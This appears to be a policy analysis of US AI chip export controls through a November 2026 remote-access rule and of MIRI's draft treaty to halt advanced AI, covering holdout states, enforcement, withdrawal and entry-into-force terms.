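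| October 2023 | Extended licences to many more countries, and to Chinese companies' branches anywhere | Buyers in Southeast Asia, and apparently rental |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide | Purchases within the quotas |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Much the same as in 2023 |
| November 2026 | Added five countries and a worldwide control on rental | Countries not yet listed, and rental inside the United States |

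BIS made the 2023 change after seeing Chinese organisations use third countries to divert or gain access to restricted goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new destinations included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) counts 24 countries of specific concern for diversion and 22 under arms embargoes. BIS also asked for comments on cloud computing at the time, three years before it wrote a rule on renting chips.

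Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than their economies would suggest, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article attributes this to demand moving from China to Southeast Asia, mostly because Chinese companies could apparently rent chips there legally, though some of the hardware was probably diverted too.

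The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies were in the top tier, and Macau and the states under arms embargoes, including China, were in the bottom one. Every other country got a quota of 790 million units of processing performance, or about 50,000 advanced chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances.

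A quota of 50,000 H100s would have been far too generous for a strict treaty, because at MIRI's assumed speed that many chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in the proposals, in under eight months. But the rule covered smuggling routes that nobody had used yet, because its limits applied to countries whether or not they had been caught.

Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies. For the next 18 months, most companies in Malaysia or Singapore could again buy the best chips without a licence. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign branches, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered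 Entities* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule and replaces it with two main controls, along with separate changes for chip foundries.

One measure is the American licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which also covers transfers within those countries. BIS will judge applications case by case, partly on how well the country's own export controls work and how far it cooperates with American enforcement, according to The National Law Review (2026). This gives Malaysia a reason to close the gaps in its permit system.

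Exporters using the exemption for buyers with American headquarters must file monthly reports naming the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. The reports will give BIS a monthly list of what American-owned firms receive in the five countries, but they do not show whether the chips stay there.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns governments that tolerate evasion about possible penalties, including import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system, and blacklisting of the foreign companies and people involved. A transit state that breaks no law of its own could still be penalised for what its traders do.

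Chips going to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved parties, as Holland & Knight explain. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) traces this arrangement to a separate July 2026 rule that gave the country "Enhanced Favorable Treatment", and reports that BIS will presume approval when a licence is still required. In 2023 the country was on the list of places that raised concerns about diversion. Vetting individual buyers may justify the easier terms, but BIS could have offered the same vetting to Malaysia.

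The other is the licence a supplier needs for chips it knows are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives restricted companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. Restricted companies are those with headquarters in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or 19 other states under American arms embargoes. Four of Nvidia's GB300 racks exceed the threshold, as do 758 H100s. The count includes access by these companies' subsidiaries and access across data centres that work together over a network.

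If a data centre can't or won't tell the supplier how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The control also covers a customer from a permitted country that trains or provides models for a restricted company. A data centre that later starts serving restricted companies also needs a licence, because the change counts as a new transfer. BIS will judge these licence applications case by case. It exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop.

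Data centres that already serve restricted companies on a significant scale have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then is not enough.

Although the threshold was not designed for a training limit, a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP could use it with a wide margin, because a company with 758 H100s would need about 42 years to reach that total. The same company could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁵ in about five months, so the threshold is too high for a treaty with MIRI's limit.

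The margin would shrink if a company could rent just under the threshold from many data centres. The data centres would probably count as linked if the company used them together to train one model, but each operator would see only its own share. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that it is also unclear whether an operator must add up the access it gives to separate restricted customers.

The National Law Review concludes that the control also does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre in the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. This could be sensible, since American authorities can inspect the site, but it is a strange gap in a rule whose stated purpose is to keep that computing power from Chinese companies.

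### Do the routes really move?

The history of US chip export controls is fairly good evidence that trade shifts in response to controls. The United States restricted sales to China, then found Chinese buyers using third countries. It restricted sales to many of those countries too, and imports rose in Southeast Asian countries it had left off the list. Part of the trade also shifted from buying chips to renting them.

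It is weaker evidence about smuggling alone. Southeast Asian imports would have grown anyway as Western cloud companies built data centres there, and much of the Chinese business was rental, done openly. Nobody has published figures that separate these causes. It is also too early to see where buyers have gone since 19 November.

It is clearer that smugglers moved faster than BIS. According to Allen, large H100 smuggling operations were under way a few months after the 2023 extension. BIS did not require licences for most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore until November 2026. Politics caused part of the delay, because the Diffusion Rule would have covered both countries a year and a half earlier.

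If a registry treaty banned chip sales to all non-members, its agency would not need to guess which outside country smugglers would use next. Smugglers would then have more reason to look for a member with lax controls, as the CFC traders did. The agency would need a power like the Commerce Secretary's to tighten the terms for one country, and would have to use that power within weeks.

### Early effects and criticism

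Malaysia has promised to comply and, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve the firms that Washington has blacklisted. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that in mid-November the trade minister said he would notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements once Washington had formally communicated them. About a week later his ministry had still issued no official notice, although the 90 days had already begun.

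The economic damage will probably be modest for Malaysia but serious for some companies. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that in the worst case, with data centres disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction postponed, growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower. The economy grew 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. But data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year. YTL Power, whose data-centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in the week before BIS released the rule, as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed.

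Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for the whole rule. Its power comes from a 2018 law about exports, and it had supported a bill to extend that power to cloud computing, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale also points to BIS's announcement that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and takes it as a sign that the government was divided. A court could strike down the rental control and leave the licences for the five countries in place.

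The most disputed part is how the rule applies to past deployments. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says this always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such retrospective claims "significant but contestable". Nvidia's 49 per cent cap would keep its partners just below the 50 per cent threshold, but companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud services may have exceeded it.

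The dispute is a good reason to define rental in the treaty's original text. If negotiators covered only chip transfers and tried to add rental later, data centres would already have long contracts, and their governments would have an industry to defend.

### What members could demand of a host state

BIS's one strong means of pressure on foreign data centres is their need for more American chips. The threat of "future export restrictions" in the 90-day clause matters to an operator that replaces its machines every few years, but not to one that already has all the chips it wants.

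If a treaty banned all chip sales to non-members, a non-member host would have no future shipments to lose and so would have little reason to screen its customers. Members could still bar their own companies from renting chips there and tell their banks to refuse payments to its data centres. These measures would reduce the host's income, but customers from other non-member states could still rent from it.

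Members could instead keep supplying chips to data centres whose host governments accepted the full set of controls on use. Operators would have to identify the final customers, including their tenants' customers, and let inspectors see large jobs. This might be workable at a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a banned run would occupy tens of thousands of chips for a year and the operator would almost certainly notice. Under MIRI's limit, inspectors would have to watch jobs on a few dozen chips, and a host state willing to allow that would have little reason to stay out of the treaty.

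## How could holdouts be brought in, and how many can a treaty tolerate?

Members of a chip registry need to know why a government has refused to join before they decide how to respond. An offer that wins over a small country dependent on re-exports would not persuade a nuclear power that wants its own superintelligence.

### Why a government might refuse

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. A state that joins under MIRI's draft has to locate its clusters, move them into declared buildings and assign an agency to track AI researchers. Scher and colleagues would have the Executive Council's members, initially the United States and China, pay for the international agency. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also wants richer members to give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. It expects the founders to have done the most expensive monitoring work before small countries join.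 A country with two data centres would need little help, so members would be making a mistake if they let cost keep it out.

States that stay out for profit are harder to bring in, because the treaty would stop some of the trade that their ports or data centres depend on. Members should not compensate a hub for lost smuggling income, but they can offer it legal business. If members let their own companies rent computing power only from registered data centres, a host state would have to join to win or keep those customers.

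A government that refuses to join the treaty on grounds of sovereignty may accept a narrower commitment. Under Article 35 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the general rules for treaties, a non-member can take on individual obligations by accepting them in writing. A state could promise to report its chips and admit inspectors without accepting the limits on training or research. This would keep the registry nearly complete, but members bound by the full treaty might ask for the same terms.

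Distrust of Washington and Beijing is a reasonable objection to MIRI's draft, and a second version of the text shows how answering it would make the treaty harder to amend. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-seat council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by region. Most decisions need a simple majority, but a single member's objection can block an amendment. In MIRI's version, an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees, even for members who had no vote on it.

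The wider council is fairer to small states, but neither the United States nor China could veto an inspection of itself, which might keep both of them out. Scher and colleagues defend the small council, arguing that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster. A compromise would keep the two vetoes but let other members reject amendments.

The last motive for staying out is a wish to build advanced AI. If a government wants to build it mainly because it fears that its rivals are doing so, members could show it inspection results from those rivals' data centres. If the government wants to get ahead while others have stopped, no reward the treaty can offer will be enough, because the treaty is meant to stop countries from building advanced AI.

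Governments do not always state their real reasons for refusing to join, and a hub that profits from loose controls may cite sovereignty instead. Members can test this objection by offering a narrow arrangement, such as a private inventory of the state's chips. A state that refuses even that probably has another reason for staying out.

### Rewards and pressure, tried on three states

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes rewarding states that join and penalizing those that don't. Members would get to use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. Non-members would lose access to chips and chipmaking tools, and members would refuse to import AI services developed in those countries. Members could then impose trade restrictions, financial sanctions and visa bans. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could take "protective actions", which include sabotage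 and military strikes.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each measure would work on three kinds of holdout.

| Measure | Small transit state | Rich chip buyer | Nuclear-armed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised computing | Useful, but local demand is small | Attractive for ordinary AI services | Useless for military work |
| Help with costs | Often decisive | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Chip denial | Ends the legal transit trade | Strong, unless someone else will sell | Strong only if it cannot make chips |
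| Import ban on AI services | No effect, as it sells none | Painful if it hosts foreign customers | Slight if its home market is large |
| Sanctions | Strong, but hard on bystanders | Strong, if members can do without its money or oil | Costly to both sides, with a poor record |
| Protective actions | Little to strike | Feasible, at great diplomatic cost | Risk of nuclear war |

Access to supervised computing is a limited reward for joining, because outsiders may rent chips in members' data centres and would get much of the benefit without the duties. Banning those rentals would push customers towards data centres that nobody inspects. Members could instead charge outsiders full price and give poorer members a free or cheap allocation, so that they still had a reason to join.

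The ban on AI services is also meant to protect companies in member states. The MIRI team worries that companies in holdouts, free of the cost of monitoring, would undercut them and so give them a reason to lobby their governments against joining. Officials could not easily tell which model a foreign company had used behind a product, so the ban would work best against named providers.

A rich holdout could also hire a few dozen top AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier work. MIRI's draft therefore forbids members and their citizens to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere, and the MIRI team wants researchers who move abroad to do such work to risk arrest. The draft also provides for paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them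 more expensive for a holdout to recruit.

Sanctions look strongest against rich countries that buy their chips. The MIRI team points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Sanctions would work this well only if both the United States and China joined the treaty. If China stayed out, a Gulf state that the United States had cut off could turn to China.

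Scher and colleagues offer North Korea as an example of how governments deal with a state that seeks dangerous technology, but they concede that the penalties did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. The *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, records six North Korean nuclear tests since 2006.

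### Protective actions and the law

Article XII of MIRI's draft lets a member act alone against another member or an outsider if it has credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. The member may hack or seize chip clusters, or bomb the buildings that house them. Except in emergencies, it should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other members promise not to retaliate.

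The main legal difficulty is Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. This does not prevent chip denial or import bans, since members are only restricting themselves. But a holdout has never accepted the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so it does not breach the treaty by exceeding it. It also has not agreed to treat a strike on its data centre as anything other than an attack.

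Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty's rules to bind states that haven't joined once those rules have become customary international law. That would take wide and consistent practice among states, and a government that had objected from the beginning could usually claim an exemption.

Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. Far fewer would extend this to a training run that might, after several more runs, lead to a dangerous system. The Security Council could authorise force, but any of its five permanent members could veto that.

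The trigger is also very sensitive, because MIRI's draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits aims at superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A laboratory in a holdout state that repeated either run would be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence for doing what companies did openly in 2025. The requirement that actions be necessary and proportionate should rule out bombing the laboratory, but the member that wants to act judges this first. The Executive Council reviews that judgement later, by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

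Defenders of the clause can reply that powerful states will attack programmes they fear whatever a treaty contains. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit rule deters better than an unspoken one and gives governments grounds to object to abuse. This is a fair point about the members' own conduct, but it does less to reassure a holdout, which would see two great powers giving themselves permission to attack.

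A threat to destroy a nuclear-armed state's AI chips is hard to believe. Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence built outside the treaty as dangerous as a large nuclear war, and a leader who agreed might accept a serious risk of nuclear retaliation to prevent it. But a government that agreed would probably have joined the treaty. The threat is therefore aimed mostly at governments that think the danger is exaggerated, and they would tend to see it as a bluff or as cover for some other motive. Members would do better to keep chips away from a nuclear-armed holdout early than to rely on destroying them later.

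### Leaving the treaty

MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving, which is long for an arms control treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would require six months, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). During the year, the departing state must place its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with such a requirement.

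A year's notice period deals with a state that joins, collects chips and then leaves, as long as the state cooperates. A state that leaves to race could expel the inspectors on the first day, and with 20,000 H100s it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP within a day. The notice period would still help the members legally, because a departing state that seized its clusters during that year would be breaking a treaty that still bound it.

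Scher and colleagues describe stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently shut the clusters down. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep running. Members could place their main clusters in third countries, which would confiscate them if the owner withdrew. These safeguards would make withdrawal less dangerous, but they would also make the treaty less attractive to sign.

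The wind-down rule discourages joining. A rich state that stays out keeps the 20,000 chips it already has. If it joins and later withdraws, it loses them all, including those it bought before the treaty existed, and the draft includes no compensation. Members could soften this by agreeing to buy a departing state's chips at market value. At 2025 prices, 20,000 H100s would have cost about $625 million, which is little compared with the harm of a major state refusing to sign.

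A chip treaty should also require a state that suspends its withdrawal to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave. When North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, it gave one day's notice instead of three months, arguing that it had already served the other 89 days in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal.

### When does it pay to join a club?

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental treaties. A country that cuts pollution pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each government would like the others to sign. In work published in 1994, Scott Barrett studied self-enforcing agreements, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that these agreements tended to attract only a few countries when cooperation would achieve a great deal.

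Barrett showed a few years later that trade restrictions change states' incentives to join. If members trade only with each other, an outsider loses little when the treaty has few members and a lot when it has many. There can then be two stable outcomes, one with hardly any members and one with nearly all states inside. The difficulty is getting enough states to join to pass the tipping point between them.

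For a chip treaty, the condition for joining can be put very simply:

s × V + R > C

V is what the country would gain each year from buying chips abroad, and s is the share of the supply that members control. R is the value of any rewards reserved for members, and C is the cost of membership, including whatever the government has to give up.

Suppose a country gains $200 million a year from imported chips, membership would cost it $150 million, and there are no rewards for joining. If members control 90 per cent of the supply, staying out costs the country $180 million, so it joins. If China stays out and is willing to sell to non-members, leaving members with only 60 per cent of the supply, staying out costs the country $120 million, so it does not join.

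A chip club that included the few states that make the chips could start with a high s, so it might begin past Barrett's tipping point. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies on the same incentive.

In 2015, William Nordhaus tested whether tariffs could bring countries into a climate agreement. He simulated 15 regions that could each join a club with an agreed minimum carbon price. Members put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no coalition that cut emissions much was stable. With tariffs of a few per cent, most or all regions joined when the carbon price was moderate. At $100 a tonne, the highest price he tried, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in.

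Nordhaus's result suggests that stricter chip treaties will need heavier penalties to bring in holdouts. A registry with a high training limit would restrict most countries very little, so modest pressure might be enough. MIRI's limits on training and research are much more restrictive, so its treaty would need the heaviest penalties, and it could also tolerate the fewest holdouts. It also has a problem that climate clubs lack, because when members stop building advanced AI, an outsider that continues has less competition. C therefore rises for any government with AI ambitions of its own.

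His tariff also differs from MIRI's measures in covering all goods. Chip denial or a ban on AI services would do little harm to a holdout that makes its own chips and sells few such services abroad, but a tariff on its cars and steel would hurt it. Such a tariff would probably break current trade rules, and large holdouts could retaliate. The simulation also applies only to governments that weigh costs and benefits in money, which a state seeking a military advantage may not do.

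### Whose signatures should a treaty wait for?

Negotiators also have to decide how many states must ratify before a treaty takes effect. The CTBT, which bans all nuclear test explosions, requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, these were the states that had research or power reactors when governments negotiated the treaty.

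The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. By September 2025, 178 states had ratified it, including 35 of the 44. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed but had no ratification in force, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which raised the number of missing states from eight to nine.

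The list was meant to assure the nuclear powers that they would not give up testing while a rival stayed free to continue. Governments considering a halt to AI development would want the same assurance. But the list included states whose absence would not have made the treaty useless, and India objected to a clause that put pressure on it to join. A similar list for chips, say of every country with a large data centre, would give dozens of governments a veto and be out of date within a few years.

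Neither version of the MIRI treaty has an article on entry into force. This omission could do more harm than a badly chosen list of states that must ratify. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty without such a rule takes effect only when every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound. If 150 governments negotiated the treaty, any one of them could keep it from taking effect.

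A better rule would name only the states without which the registry could not work. The United States, China and South Korea would have to ratify, and Taiwan would have to accept inspection through a separate arrangement. The Netherlands and Japan could at first stop selling chipmaking tools to outsiders instead of ratifying. Each of these governments would have a veto, but each already has one in practice. Other states could join later, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, although that treaty set a minimum share of world consumption instead of naming countries.

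Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, so chip factories could start reporting their output as soon as governments signed. The CTBT offers a precedent, as its organisation has certified 307 monitoring facilities and already receives data from states, although nobody can request an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. Article 18 also requires a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose, unless the state has made clear that it will not join. Members could argue that this forbids stockpiling chips in the meantime.

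### Which absences are tolerable, and for how long?

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a poor test of which holdouts a treaty could tolerate. Thirty-two H100s can perform that much computation in a year, so under a strict reading the treaty could not tolerate a holdout with even one small cluster. But models trained with that much computation already exist. A holdout becomes dangerous when it can train models well beyond these, and nobody knows how much computation that would take.

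Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms. A holdout would need about 32,000 H100s to reach that total in a year. If algorithms outside the treaty keep getting three times as efficient each year, a smaller stock will eventually be enough. The table shows how long that would take for a holdout whose stock stopped growing.

| Chips in the holdout | Time until one year's work equals 10²⁷ FLOP today |
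|---|---|
| 100 H100s | About 5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | About 3 years |
| 20,000 H100s | About 5 months |

Chip failures would not add much to these times. Even if a fifth of the chips failed every year, far more than the study of Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found, 1,000 chips would still reach the mark in about four years. Slower progress in algorithms would add more. If algorithmic efficiency tripled only every two years, 1,000 chips would need more than six years, so keeping researchers out of holdouts may delay them longer than waiting for their hardware to break.

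On these assumptions, most countries could stay out for several years, because they have few AI chips and suppliers would refuse to sell them more. A transit state could stay out on the same terms if members also kept their shipments away from its ports. A rich buyer with 20,000 chips would have to accept inspection within months, even if it never joined.

No treaty could work without the United States, China and the other main chip producers. A treaty could tolerate a nuclear-armed holdout with no chip industry only while that state has few AI chips. Members could not safely take the chips away later, so they would have to stop selling chips to that state before they finished negotiating.
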